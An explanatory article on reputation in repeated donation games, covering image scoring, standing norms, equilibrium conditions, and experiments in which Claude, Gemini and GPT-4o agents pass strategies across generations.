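# How language-model agents build, read and exploit reputations in repeated donation games

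## The donation game and what a reputation does in it

The donation game, or donor game, is a model of helping that biologists, economists and game theorists use to study cooperation among strangers. One player, the donor, can give another player, the recipient, a benefit b at a cost c to the donor, where b is larger than c. The recipient cannot repay the donor. A donor therefore gains from helping only if other players later treat helpers better than those who refuse, which requires them to know who helped. A reputation is this knowledge in any form, such as a score, a label like "good" or "bad", or a list of past actions.

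Since 2024, researchers have run the game with language-model agents, which are language models that a program prompts to act as players, often with some memory of earlier rounds. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) did so in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* because they expected many agents, acting for different people and firms, to deal with one another autonomously, while most safety tests looked at a single exchange between one model and one human. The donation game takes few resources to run and shows what a group of agents does when each could gain at the others' expense.

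### One round, and why everyone may refuse

Let b = 2 and c = 1, and give two players, Ana and Ben, 10 units each. Ana is the donor. If she helps, she gives up 1 unit and Ben receives 2, so they finish with 9 and 12. If she refuses, both keep 10. Helping raises the pair's total from 20 to 21 but leaves Ana with 1 unit less, so she refuses if this is the only round and she cares only about her own holdings.

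Suppose everyone in a population acts once as donor and once as recipient. If everyone helps, each player gives up 1 unit and receives 2, for a net gain of 1. If everyone refuses, nobody gains anything. A lone refuser among helpers gains 2 units, and a lone helper among refusers loses 1. Each player therefore does 1 unit better by refusing, whatever the others do, but if they all refuse, each misses out on the 1 unit they would have gained if everyone had helped.

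### Direct and indirect reciprocity

One escape is direct reciprocity, in which Ana helps Ben because he helped her before or may help her later. Under indirect reciprocity, Ana helps Ben because of how he treated somebody else, or because a third player who learns of her help may then help her. According to *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, direct reciprocity needs only Ana's own memory of Ben, while indirect reciprocity draws on what a whole group remembers.

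Both motives can be at work when the same people keep meeting, so an experimenter who wants to study reputation has to rule out direct repayment. Random rematching does this in a large population. *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) simulated 100 players who had 2.5 interactions each on average, and the chance of meeting the same partner twice was negligible. Small groups need a stricter schedule. Vallinder and Hughes paired their 12 agents so that no agent ever faced a previous partner. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) used a single round-robin, in which each pair meets exactly once. With repayment ruled out, Ana's help can benefit her only through what her later partners know about it.

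### Image scoring

Nowak and Sigmund's image score is the simplest form of reputation. Every player starts at 0. A donor gains a point for helping and loses one for refusing, whoever the recipient is, and the recipient's score stays the same. A player's strategy is a threshold k, and the player helps only recipients whose score is at least k.

In the following sequence Ana, Ben and Dee use a threshold of 0, Cal never helps, and no pair meets twice.

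| Round | Donor | Recipient (score) | Action | Donor's new score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cal | Ben (0) | refuses | −1 |
| 2 | Ben | Ana (0) | helps | +1 |
| 3 | Dee | Ben (+1) | helps | +1 |
| 4 | Ana | Cal (−1) | refuses | −1 |
| 5 | Dee | Ana (−1) | refuses | 0 |

With b = 2 and c = 1, Ben gives up 1 unit in round 2 and receives 2 from Dee in round 3, although Dee owes him nothing. Cal saves 1 unit in round 1 but misses out on 2 in round 4. Up to this point the score works as intended, because it makes helping more profitable than cheating.

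Nowak and Sigmund then let such strategies compete, with players leaving offspring in proportion to their winnings. The thresholds ran from −5 (help everyone) to +6 (help no one). With a benefit ten times the cost, the strategy with a threshold of 0 had displaced all the others after 166 generations.

They also tried strategies that depended on the donor's own score. Some donors helped a recipient with a good enough score only while their own score was low, on the reasoning that a donor with a high score doesn't need a higher one. When all scores were public, donors using the most common strategy of this type stopped helping once their own score reached 1. When only some players saw each action, donors using the most common one kept helping until their score reached 4, since some of their help went unseen. These populations cooperated in a little over half of their interactions. In populations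 whose strategies depended only on the donor's own score, cooperation stayed below 0.1 percent. Concern for its own score can keep a player helping, but a good score benefits the player only if others consider it when deciding whether to help.

### The cost of refusing a cheat

Round 4 of the table shows the flaw in image scoring. Ana refuses to help Cal because he is a cheat, as her strategy requires, but loses a point for it. In round 5, Dee sees Ana's score of −1 and refuses to help her. Had Ana helped Cal, she would have given up 1 unit, raised her score to +1 and received 2 units from Dee, leaving her 1 unit better off. Dee also loses a point for refusing Ana, who had done nothing wrong.

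Players who always help never run into this trouble. Vallinder and Hughes call them second-order free riders. They bear the cost of helping but leave the cost of refusing cheats to others. When there are no cheats, they earn exactly as much as players who discriminate, so their numbers can drift upwards. In Nowak and Sigmund's longer simulations, which allowed for mutation, this produced endless cycles. Discriminating players drove out the cheats, unconditional helpers slowly replaced the discriminating players, and the cheats then returned to exploit the unconditional helpers. Cooperation lasted much longer in simulations without unconditional helpers.

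Later theorists judged the flaw more severely. Leimar and Hammerstein (2001), in *Evolution of cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, argued that it would not be in an individual's interest to use image scoring at all. Panchanathan and Boyd (2003), in *A tale of two defectors*, added errors to the model and found that indirect reciprocity could not then be based on image scoring. A single accidental refusal gives a helpful player a bad score, the next donor loses a point for refusing that player, and bad scores spread among players who all meant to follow the rule.

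### Justified punishment and the leading eight

The solution is to judge a refusal by who was refused. Under the "standing" rule, which the economist Robert Sugden proposed, everyone begins in good standing and loses it by failing to help a recipient in good standing. Refusing someone in bad standing does not harm the donor's standing, and theorists call such a refusal justified punishment. In the table, Ana's refusal in round 4 would leave her in good standing, and Dee would help her in round 5. A player who always helps would have given up 1 unit to help Cal and ended in the same good standing as Ana, who gave up nothing, so helping players in bad standing no longer has an advantage over refusing them.

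The repair requires more information. To judge Ana, Dee must know that Ana refused and also what kind of player Cal was. An image score does not contain this second-order information.

Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, describe a social norm as an action rule, which determines whom donors help, and an assessment rule, which determines whether observers then assign the donor a good or a bad reputation. Image scoring is a first-order norm because its assessment depends only on the donor's action. In a second-order norm, the assessment also depends on the recipient's reputation, and in a third-order norm, it depends on the donor's existing reputation as well.

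In 2004 Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched this space exhaustively. Donor and recipient can each be good or bad, which makes four situations and 2⁴ = 16 possible action rules. An observer also sees whether the donor helped, which makes eight situations and 2⁸ = 256 possible assessment rules. Of the 4,096 combinations, only eight both kept cooperation high and were evolutionarily stable, meaning that a rare newcomer with a different strategy could not do better than the residents. These are the "leading eight". Glynatsi and colleagues sum up what they have in common:

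- Good donors help good recipients and stay good.
- A donor who refuses a good recipient becomes bad.
- A good donor may refuse a bad recipient and stay good.
- A bad donor can recover a good reputation by helping a good recipient.

These principles determine the judgment in five of the observer's eight situations. The other three are a good donor who helps a bad recipient, a bad donor who helps a bad recipient, and a bad donor who refuses a bad recipient. Each of these can be judged good or bad, and the 2³ = 8 possible combinations are the eight norms. For example, a good donor who helps a bad recipient stays good under the norm called Simple Standing but becomes bad under Stern Judging, which counts as good only donors who help good recipients and refuse bad ones.

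The leading eight succeed partly because of the setting. In *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026) tested 1,048,576 combinations of strategy and norm across a wider family of two-player dilemmas, again with small rates of error. Only one of the leading eight, Consistent Standing, was stable in every dilemma. Ohtsuki and Iwasa also assumed that reputations are public and that everyone agrees on them. In a group where each player forms a private opinion from partial evidence, Dee may think well of Cal while Ana does not, and Ana's justified refusal to donate to Cal then looks to Dee like meanness. Whether cooperation is an equilibrium also depends on how often players know one another's reputations.

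### What people do in the laboratory

Wedekind and Milinski (2000), in *Cooperation through image scoring in humans*, had Swiss students play the game. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (Milinski, 2016) describes the design. Eight groups of ten students played under pseudonyms for six rounds, and each student was donor once and recipient once in every round. Giving cost the donor 2 Swiss francs and brought the recipient 4, the same ratio as in the example above. The experimenters told the students that direct reciprocity was impossible and showed each donor all the recipient's earlier decisions. In seven of the eight groups, the recipients who got money had a higher average image score than those who got nothing.

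That result fits both image scoring and standing, since helpful people do well under either. Milinski and colleagues designed an experiment in 2001 to tell the two apart. They formed 23 groups of six people and added to each a seventh player, secretly instructed always to refuse. If people judged by standing, refusing this player would be justified and would not hurt the refuser's reputation. But later donors refused people who had refused this player almost as often as image scoring predicts, and much more often than standing predicts. The participants seem to have expected this, because those who refused the seventh player made up for it by refusing others less.

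So people used image scoring, the rule that theorists had found inadequate. Milinski's explanation is that standing demands too much memory. To judge a refusal, you need to know whether the person refused deserved it, which depends on how that person treated somebody else, and so on back through earlier interactions. A single missing observation can break this chain, whereas an image score of +15 stays positive if a few are missing. However, Glynatsi and colleagues call the human evidence on justified punishment mixed, so the question is still open.

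In another experiment covered in Milinski's review, Dirk Semmann and colleagues had 20 groups of six people contribute to a common pool under two pseudonyms, only one of which carried over into a later game where others could reward them. Contributions were much higher under the name that carried over. The same people played the same pool game under both names, so the difference comes from whether a good reputation could help them later.

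### How a language model becomes a player

A language model reads and writes text, so the experimenter has to put every part of the game into words. Vallinder and Hughes used a fixed set of instructions and a new message for each decision. The instructions contain the rules: each player starts with 10 units, random pairs form each round, the recipient gets twice what the donor gives up, and the roles alternate. They also include the goal of holding as many units as possible after the final round, and the fact that the best-performing half will go on to the next generation of players. They leave out the number of rounds so that an agent cannot plan to stop giving in the last one.

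Before each decision, the agent receives a message containing its name, the strategy it wrote for itself before play began, the round number, both players' holdings and the recipient's record. In the paper's sample message, an agent with 74 units meets a recipient with 56 in round 4. According to the record, the recipient gave 60 percent of its resources to its partner in round 3. That partner had given 50 percent to another player in round 2, and the next player back in the chain had also given 50 percent in round 1. The agent reasons briefly about how its strategy applies and replies with the number of units it will give. The program then updates both players' holdings and adds the gift to the records shown to later donors.

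This setup differs from the textbook game in ways that affect what a result means. The agent chooses how much to give, not just whether to give. It sees no image score or label, so it must work out whether a gift of 20 percent was stingy or a fair response to a stingy partner. Vallinder and Hughes chose the chain of three past gifts as the least information that would still allow justified punishment. The full history would have given the agents more information, but the models they tried informally could not make use of that much. The agents are also only instructed to collect units, whereas the Swiss students played for money. Finally, a model's training text may have included the game and its standard solutions.

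Experiments of this kind can answer three questions, each of which needs its own test. The first is whether cooperation emerges, and with which models. The average gift or the group's final wealth shows this, but either figure would also be high if agents gave to everybody without reading any records. The second is whether agents use their partners' records. To find out, an experimenter has to show the same agent a generous partner and a stingy one and compare the gifts. Even agents trained specifically on the game may ignore reputation. Lin and colleagues tested several standard reinforcement-learning methods, which learn by trial and error from rewards, and found that they ended up making the same choice whatever the partner's reputation. The third question is whether agents manage their own reputations. To test this, the experimenter has to keep the partner's record the same while changing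 whether anyone who can affect the agent's later payoffs will see the gift.

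## When game theory says reputation can sustain giving

An agent may give or refuse to give whether or not it has understood the game. To judge its choice, an experimenter needs a benchmark for what a player would do if it wanted only to collect as many units as possible and expected the others to want the same. Game theorists use the idea of an equilibrium to work this out.

In game theory, a strategy is a complete plan for every situation that could arise in the game. Strategies form a Nash equilibrium if no player could do better by changing only her own. Such an equilibrium can depend on empty threats. Suppose everyone plans to refuse to give to cheats, so nobody cheats. Refusing a cheat might leave Ana worse off than giving would, but she never has to do it because nobody cheats.

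A subgame perfect equilibrium excludes such threats. At every point in the game, each player's plan for the rest of the game must be her best reply to the others' plans, even if the players would reach that point only after someone had departed from their plan. To check this, it is enough to show that no player could ever gain by departing from her plan once and then returning to it.

### A known last round

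In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply this standard to a donation game that they also gave to language-model agents. Players are paired at random each round, no pair meets twice, and each player alternates between donor and recipient. A unit received one round later is worth γ units now, where the discount factor γ is at most 1.

Suppose everyone knows that the game will last ten rounds. The donor in round 10 has no later partners to impress, so she keeps her unit, however good the recipient's record. The donor in round 9 knows that nobody will give in round 10 whatever she does, so a good reputation can't benefit her either, and she also keeps her unit. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Refusing in every round is therefore the only subgame perfect equilibrium, even if every player can see all past actions.

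The argument requires each player to be sure that the others will reason this way too. If Ana expects her partners to reward helpers until the end, she should help until she has no more turns as recipient, and then refuse. Giving early in a ten-round game is a mistake only if the other players would also work backward from round 10.

The argument against cooperation works backwards from the last round, so the players must also know which round that is. The agents in Vallinder and Hughes's experiment did not know the number of rounds, and an agent that thinks another round is likely can't reason this way. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless count the experiment among those with a finite horizon, in which cooperation is not an equilibrium.

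### Gifts that nobody else sees

When the game has no known end, whether reputation can sustain giving depends on who learns of each gift. Zhu and colleagues find that if only the donor and the recipient learn of it, universal refusal is again the only subgame perfect equilibrium. Ana's future income is then the same whether or not she helps, so she keeps her unit.

The proof assumes that other players respond only to public information. But a recipient who gets nothing might respond by refusing to help his next partner, who might do the same, until the refusals reached the donor who started them. Fear of this could in principle give Ana a reason to help, so the result does not cover groups in which bad treatment spreads from one player to the next.

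### What a donor stands to lose in public

If everyone sees every action, giving can be an equilibrium. Zhu and colleagues show this with a strategy called grim trigger: everyone helps until somebody refuses, and after the first refusal nobody ever helps again. Consider a donor at a point where nobody has refused yet. If she helps, she pays c now, receives b in the next round, pays c in the round after that, and so on. Her discounted total is

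−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c)(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = (γb − c) / (1 − γ²).

If she refuses, she gets nothing now or later. For any γ below 1 the denominator is positive, so helping is at least as good as refusing when γb ≥ c, or γ ≥ c/b. The discounted benefit she receives next round must be at least as large as what she gives up now.

With b = 2 and c = 1, the threshold is 1/2:

| γ | Gain over the first two rounds (2γ − 1) | Total if giving continues |
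|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 4.21 |

The discount factor can also represent the probability of another round. If that probability is 1/2, a benefit of 2 in the next round is worth 1 on average, which equals the cost of helping. Such a game lasts only two rounds on average, so reputation can sustain giving even in short games. A larger benefit lowers the minimum probability needed. Zhu and colleagues set b = 5 and c = 1 for their agents, which makes that minimum 0.2, and used a discount factor γ of 0.99 in their main tests.

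The threshold doesn't depend on a rule as harsh as grim trigger, under which a single accidental refusal ends all giving. Under the leading eight norms, a donor who refuses a good recipient can restore her reputation by helping a good recipient later. When roles alternate, refusing saves her c now but loses her b in the next round, which is worth γb to her now. She restores her reputation in the round after that, when she would have been helping anyway, so the condition is again γb ≥ c. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, reach nearly the same condition, γ > c/b, for agents that learn by trial and error. Their condition holds for all eight norms, provided that players almost always know each other's reputations.

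Glynatsi and colleagues calculate how much more a player with a good reputation can expect to earn than one with a bad reputation. In their model, chance decides in each round who is donor and who is recipient, and players do not discount the future. By their equation, the difference under the leading eight is exactly b if errors are very rare, because a player with a bad reputation misses one gift, on average, before her next turn as donor, when she can recover her good reputation. A donor therefore gives up c to keep a reputation worth b.

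### Hearing about it from the recipient

In a large group, few players could watch every exchange. Zhu and colleagues therefore analyse a version with gossip, in which only the donor and the recipient see the action and the recipient then sends everyone a message about it. They argue that the threshold is still c/b if recipients report truthfully and donors refuse anyone whom a message has ever named as a refuser. A recipient has no incentive to lie or to tell the truth, because later donors judge her by what others have reported about her, so her own report doesn't affect her payoff.

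However, the strategy in their proof has the same flaw as image scoring. If Ana refuses Cal because earlier messages named him as a refuser, Cal truthfully reports that Ana refused him, and nobody helps Ana again. When γb is greater than c, she does better by helping him. The threat to refuse Cal is then not credible, so the strategies are not subgame perfect.

The proof would still fail if the whole group stopped giving after any reported refusal. A recipient who got nothing would then gain by claiming she had received a gift, because this would keep everyone else giving. The standing rule avoids both problems if the messages show who refused whom.

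### When only some players know the score

Information can also be incomplete because donors don't always know whom they are dealing with. Let q be the probability that a donor knows the recipient's image score. Discriminating players help unless they know that the recipient is a cheat. The payoffs in *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* show how large q has to be. When two discriminating players meet and each has a turn as donor, each earns b − c. A cheat who meets a discriminating player goes unrecognised with probability 1 − q, and so earns (1 − q)b on average. In a population made up almost entirely of discriminating players, cheating doesn't pay if

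b − c > (1 − q)b, or qb > c.

With b = 2 and c = 1, donors must know the score more than half the time.

Geng and colleagues combine this condition with discounting and find that discriminating is stable under image scoring if and only if γq > c/b. In the example, q must then exceed 0.56 when γ is 0.9. However, their agents always refuse recipients with a bad reputation and learn only whether to help those with a good one. An agent free to choose could help a recipient with a bad reputation to protect its own score. Both conditions specify when discriminating players can hold out against cheats, but not whether they can hold out against unconditional helpers.

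### A theorem for repeated play and for changing partners

The argument extends beyond donation games. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers any one-off game with a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that every player prefers to it. According to its Theorem 1, if players meet the same partner repeatedly and the continuation probability δ is high enough, they can obtain the preferred outcome's payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium. The same holds when partners change every round, as long as players can see the full history of their partners, their partners' partners, and so on.

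The proof for repeated play again uses grim trigger. Everyone plays their part in the preferred outcome until someone departs from it, and from then on everyone plays the original equilibrium. Nobody gains by departing during the punishment, because the players are then repeating a Nash equilibrium. A player who departs earlier gains once, but in every later round she loses the difference between her payoffs in the two outcomes. If the game is likely enough to continue, these losses outweigh the gain.

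For games in which partners change, Tewolde and colleagues replace the general breakdown with the standing rule. A player loses her good label only if she departs from the preferred outcome against a partner who has a good label. If either partner has a bad label, both play the original equilibrium. Players need the higher-order records to work out these labels.

One of the games in *CoopEval* is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players choose at the same time. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. This amounts to two simultaneous donation games with b = 2 and c = 1, plus 1 unit for each player.

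Cooperating in every round is worth 2/(1 − δ). A player who defects gets 3 now and 1 in every later round, for a total of 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that cooperation is at least as good when 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so the threshold is δ = 1/2, which is again c/b. With changing partners, this threshold applies while everyone is in good standing. If only half of a player's possible partners are in good standing, a good label earns the player the extra unit only half the time, and the threshold rises to 2/3.

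Tewolde and colleagues set δ at 0.8 but showed their agents only the last three rounds. When records are cut short like this, or lack higher-order information, theory supports only the weaker result that cooperation is a Nash equilibrium. The threatened punishment is large enough to deter defection, because a defector gains 1 immediately but loses 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 ≈ 1.95 over the three rounds in which the record counts against her. However, nothing guarantees that her partners would want to punish her.

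### Universal refusal is always an equilibrium

None of these results rules out a population in which nobody gives. If everyone else refuses whatever the records or messages show, Ana loses c by giving and changes nobody's behaviour. Refusing is her best reply after any history, so universal refusal is a subgame-perfect equilibrium however high γ is and however complete the records are. Zhu et al. and Tewolde et al. both point this out for their own games. The theory therefore shows that giving is possible under certain conditions, but doesn't predict whether a particular group will give.

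Whether reputation sustains giving depends on what the players expect of each other and on how they adjust. In simulations by Geng and colleagues, learning agents that began by always refusing could reach each of the leading eight strategies. Because such agents learn from small samples, chance variation can move them from one equilibrium to another. Language-model agents whose weights stay fixed during a game do not learn this way, and must form their expectations from their training, the instructions and what they observe as they play.

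### When a gift is a mistake

An agent told to maximise its own payoff should refuse to give if no later partner will learn of the gift, or if it and its partners all know which round is last and can reason backward from it. Under the standing rule, it should also refuse to help a recipient in bad standing, because it loses c by helping and doesn't improve its position. In a public game with γ above c/b, refusing may also be correct if the agent has good reason to expect everyone else to refuse.

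The benchmark applies to the game described in the agents' instructions. Zhu and colleagues stopped all their donation games after 36 rounds, but told some agents this number and others that play would continue indefinitely. Giving could be an equilibrium only for the second group, and only with gossip.

An agent that gives when the equilibrium is to give nothing is making a mistake in its reasoning, but its group can profit from it. In a ten-round game with b = 2 and c = 1, players who always give gain 5 units each, while players who follow the equilibrium gain nothing. A group's wealth is therefore a poor measure of how well its members understand their incentives. A better test is whether an agent that gives under gossip stops when the experimenter announces a last round or removes the gossip. Some of the chat models that Zhu and colleagues tested kept giving.

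## Populations that pass strategies from one generation to the next

A donation game with reputations can settle into at least two stable outcomes: players reward those who give, or nobody gives. Vallinder and Hughes tested which outcome a group of language-model agents would move towards if its most successful members could pass on their advice. In December 2024 they reported results for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the findings describe the models of 2024, but other researchers still build on the design and argue about it.

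### How one generation replaces another

Each run starts with 12 agents that all use the same model. Every agent reads the rules, reasons about what might succeed and writes its strategy in one sentence. Vallinder and Hughes set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choices, to 0.8, so the 12 agents write different strategies. After 12 rounds, the six agents with the most units survive and six newcomers replace the rest. Each newcomer reads the survivors' strategies and final scores and is told to modify this advice into a strategy of its own. A run lasts ten generations.

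The model stays the same throughout, and only the collection of strategies changes. Vallinder and Hughes call this cultural evolution because the strategies vary, newcomers inherit them, and the more successful ones last longer. They interpret the end of a generation as the moment when users abandon agents that do worse than their peers, or when a company changes the model or prompt behind such agents.

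Agents that receive in the last round have an advantage unrelated to strategy. If all 12 agents gave away half their units every time, the last recipients would finish with 577 units each and the last donors with 211. Each generation therefore played the game twice, with holdings and records reset in between, so that every agent was a last-round recipient once. Survival depended on the average of an agent's two scores.

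Some agents must have faced the same partner more than once, although Vallinder and Hughes write that this never happens. Each agent plays 12 rounds, and because the roles alternate, six of the agents always donate in odd rounds and the other six in even rounds. An agent can therefore be paired only with the six in the other group, and meets each of them twice on average. The repeat meetings probably did little harm, because the sample message to a donor leaves out what the recipient once gave that donor. An agent could repay an old favour only if its own name happened to appear in the recipient's record.

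### How the score magnifies generosity

Vallinder and Hughes measure cooperation by the average number of units per agent after the last round. If a donor holding x units gives a share f of them to a recipient holding y, the donor is left with (1 − f)x and the recipient has y + 2fx. In the next round, the recipient becomes the donor and gives away a share of its larger holdings.

If every donor gives everything, the first donor goes from 10 units to 0 and the first recipient from 10 to 30. That recipient then gives away all 30, its new partner receives 60, and each pair's total doubles in every later round. After 12 rounds the total is 30 × 2¹¹ = 61,440, or 30,720 per agent. If every donor gives half, a pair's total goes from 20 to 25, then 35, then 47.5, and reaches about 788 after round 12, or 394 per agent.

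For any constant share, the total soon settles into growing by a factor of f + √(f² − f + 1) per round:

| Share given in every round | Growth per round | Average units after 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 10 |
| 25% | 15% | 53.5 |
| 50% | 37% | 394 |
| 75% | 65% | 3,483 |
| 100% | 100% | 30,720 |

Each increase of 25 percentage points in the share given multiplies the final average by between five and nine. A group that always gave 54 percent would end with 554 units per agent, more than twice the 238 units of a group that always gave 44 percent. A model whose agents finish ten times richer than another's is therefore more generous, but by much less than a factor of ten.

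### What happened in the fifteen runs

Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times with each model. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Claude Cooperates! Exploring Cultural Evolution in LLM Societies*, a podcast interview with both researchers, the host Nathan Labenz put the final average at 3,000 to 5,000 units for Claude, a couple of hundred for Gemini and practically nothing for GPT-4o. A group could reach Claude's average by always giving about three-quarters of its units, and Gemini's by always giving a little over 40 percent, so giving less than twice the share could leave Claude's agents with roughly 20 times as much as Gemini's.

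Individual runs varied a lot around the averages. In a shorter conference version from 2025, Vallinder and Hughes plot every run separately, on a scale that reaches 6,000 units for Claude, 600 for Gemini and 40 for GPT-4o. All five GPT-4o runs declined over the generations from an already low starting point. Several Gemini runs improved for a while and then collapsed. Three of the Claude runs rose steeply and two did not, so it is hard to agree with the paper's conclusion that Claude "reliably generates cooperative communities".

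Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a group has to start above some threshold of generosity to avoid sliding into mutual refusal. In the two failed Claude runs, the average gift in the first generation was 44 and 47 percent of the donor's units. In the three successful runs, it was 50, 53 and 54 percent. These figures fit a threshold, but if first-generation gifts had nothing to do with success, the two lowest of five runs would still be the two failures one time in ten. The ten additional Claude runs charted in the paper's supplement used the same settings and could test the threshold, but the supplement doesn't give their first-generation gifts.

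### What the strategies turned into

All three models wrote longer and more detailed strategies by the tenth generation, Claude most of all. One first-generation Claude agent planned to open with 40 percent and then give the average of the three gifts in the recipient's record, kept between 10 and 70 percent. A tenth-generation Claude agent opened with 62 percent. It then took a weighted average of the three gifts, with 76 percent of the weight on the recipient's own gift, added 19 percentage points and capped the result at 89 percent. It also had a separate formula for recipients who had given less than 24 percent, a small random adjustment, and an increase every seven rounds.

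The GPT-4o strategies, by contrast, became less generous. A first-generation agent opened with 20 percent and planned to give 10 points more if the recipient had given over half, and 10 points less if under half. A tenth-generation agent opened with 6 percent. It added 7 points if anyone in the record had given more than half, subtracted 4 if anyone had given less than a quarter, and never went above 42 percent. Gemini's agents hardly used numbers. They wrote of "moderate" donations and, later, of a "dynamic forgiveness factor".

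The paper's sample message to a donor shows what these rules amount to. The donor holds 74 units, and the record of its recipient, called 1_3, lists gifts of 60, 50 and 50 percent, starting with the recipient's own. Leaving out the small adjustments, and counting GPT-4o's increases from its opening gift, the four strategies give very different answers to this one record:

| Strategy | Opening gift | Gift to 1_3 | Units given |
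|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, generation 1 | 40% | 53% | 39 |
| Claude, generation 10 | 62% | 77% | 57 |
| GPT-4o, generation 1 | 20% | 30% | 22 |
| GPT-4o, generation 10 | 6% | 13% | 10 |

The 19 points added in the later Claude strategy matter more than its weights. Gifts stay where they began if everyone gives the average of what they see, but climb to the cap within three or four rounds if everyone adds 19 points to that average. Some first-generation Claude agents already wrote rules like this, including another one in the supplement that adds 10 points to the average of the three gifts.

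These rules respond to a partner's record, but they don't allow for justified punishment, which was the reason for showing the agents a chain of three gifts. Suppose the oldest gift in the record was 50 percent, and the recipient gave 30 percent to its last partner. If that partner had itself given nothing, the recipient had a good reason to give little, and the later Claude strategy gives it 44 percent. If the partner had given 90 percent, the recipient had no such reason, yet the strategy gives it 61 percent. Because the strategy averages the gifts, a partner's low gift reduces what the recipient gets, when it should excuse the recipient's own low gift. The strategy is also lenient towards refusal, as a recipient that gave nothing still gets at least a quarter of the donor's units.

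Some of the added detail had no effect. For example, the same Claude agent planned to give 7 points more in the final 14 percent of rounds, but it could not know when those rounds would come.

### Three explanations for the rise in Claude's gifts

To find the cause of the rise, Vallinder and Hughes examined each model's best run. In these runs, the average share agents gave away rose by 4.35 percent per generation for Claude and 1.23 percent for Gemini, and fell by 1.65 percent for GPT-4o.

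Claude's agents were more generous from the start, but only slightly more than Gemini's, whose gifts then grew far more slowly. A generous start may help a group to improve, but Gemini's runs show that it isn't enough.

Another possibility is that generous agents survived more often because the others rewarded them. In six of the Claude run's ten generations, the survivors had given more than the agents they outlasted. This was true of only two generations in the GPT-4o run. In a group that doesn't reward generosity, givers end up poorer and should lose in most generations, as they did there. The Claude result fits a group that rewarded givers just enough to make up for what they gave away, although ten coin tosses would also produce at least six heads 38 percent of the time. Vallinder and Hughes call the effect quite weak, and they measured it in Claude's most successful run, where it was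 most likely to appear.

Newcomers in the Claude run often gave more than the survivors whose advice they had read, while newcomers in the GPT-4o run often gave less. Good reasoning could explain both changes. A newcomer sees the survivors' scores as well as their strategies and might conclude that everyone does better when gifts are larger. It might equally conclude, as Labenz pointed out in the interview, that the way to win among generous agents is to give nothing. Alternatively, Claude may just tend to write larger numbers when it modifies a strategy, in which case gifts would rise even if survival did not depend on success. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they can't rule out such a bias without comparing newcomers' strategies against a fixed population.

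*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in a different setting. Twenty agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved arithmetic problems for payment. The program replaced any agent that went bankrupt with a new one, whose instructions were a rewritten copy of a profitable agent's. When wrong answers cost money, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent over 25 rounds. In a neutral version, the program removed two agents at random each round and copied the instructions of others at random. Accuracy still rose from 38 to 67 percent.

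With ten runs, the change in the neutral version was not statistically significant. But it was half as large as the change under selection, so rewriting alone may produce a good part of what looks like adaptation. The equivalent control for the donation game would be to choose the six survivors at random and see whether Claude's gifts still rise. Without it, nobody can tell how much of the rise came from agents rewarding one another and how much from the way Claude tends to write strategies.

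### Shorter records and other multipliers

Vallinder and Hughes tested whether the agents needed the whole chain of gifts by cutting the record to the recipient's own last gift. Cooperation then increased by less among Claude's agents, and the small gains among Gemini's disappeared. So the older gifts made a difference. They may have allowed agents to tell a justified refusal from an unjustified one, or they may only have given agents a better idea of how much the group usually gave.

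In an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Hughes described preliminary follow-up experiments that favour the second reading. Claude agents seemed to punish a recipient equally whether it had refused to donate to a cheat or had refused without that reason. He suggested testing models trained to reason at length, which might distinguish the two cases. The averaging rules in the published strategies are consistent with his preliminary result, because an agent that follows them can't excuse a refusal.

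Vallinder and Hughes also tested versions in which recipients got 1.5 or 3 times what the donor gave up, instead of twice as much. The pattern stayed the same. Claude's agents became more cooperative over the generations, Gemini's changed little, and GPT-4o's became less cooperative. Only the direction of change is comparable between versions, because the multiplier greatly affects how much agents can accumulate. If every agent in a group always gave everything, they would finish with an average of about 1,080 units at a multiplier of 1.5 and about 3.5 million at a multiplier of 3.

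### Paying to punish

In experiments with people, groups cooperated more when members could pay to punish each other. Vallinder and Hughes therefore ran a version of the game in which a donor could also spend x units to take 2x away from the recipient. In the instructions, they reminded each agent that others might punish it too.

| Model | Encounters with punishment | Effect on final units |
|---|---|---|
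| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.06% | higher, with more runs taking off |
| GPT-4o | 1.65% | little change |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.29% | much lower |

Punishment explains Gemini's losses. Its agents punished in one encounter out of seven, and every unit a donor spent on punishing reduced the pair's combined total by three units.

Claude's gains are more puzzling, because its agents almost never punished anyone. Six pairs playing 12 rounds, twice per generation for ten generations, have 1,440 encounters in a run and 7,200 in five runs. A rate of 0.06 percent means about four punishments in total, too few to have made five populations richer. The threat of punishment may have done so, if agents gave more to avoid it. The additional lines in the instructions may also have led Claude to write more generous strategies, even if the threat itself had no effect. Or the improvement may be due to chance,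 since the runs without punishment varied from failure to several thousand units. An experimenter could separate the first two explanations by mentioning punishment in the instructions but telling the agents that it is not available.

### Was giving a mistake?

Zhu and colleagues object that this game was finite. If they are right, Claude's agents misunderstood their incentives, and GPT-4o's agents, which gave almost nothing, came closer to playing correctly.

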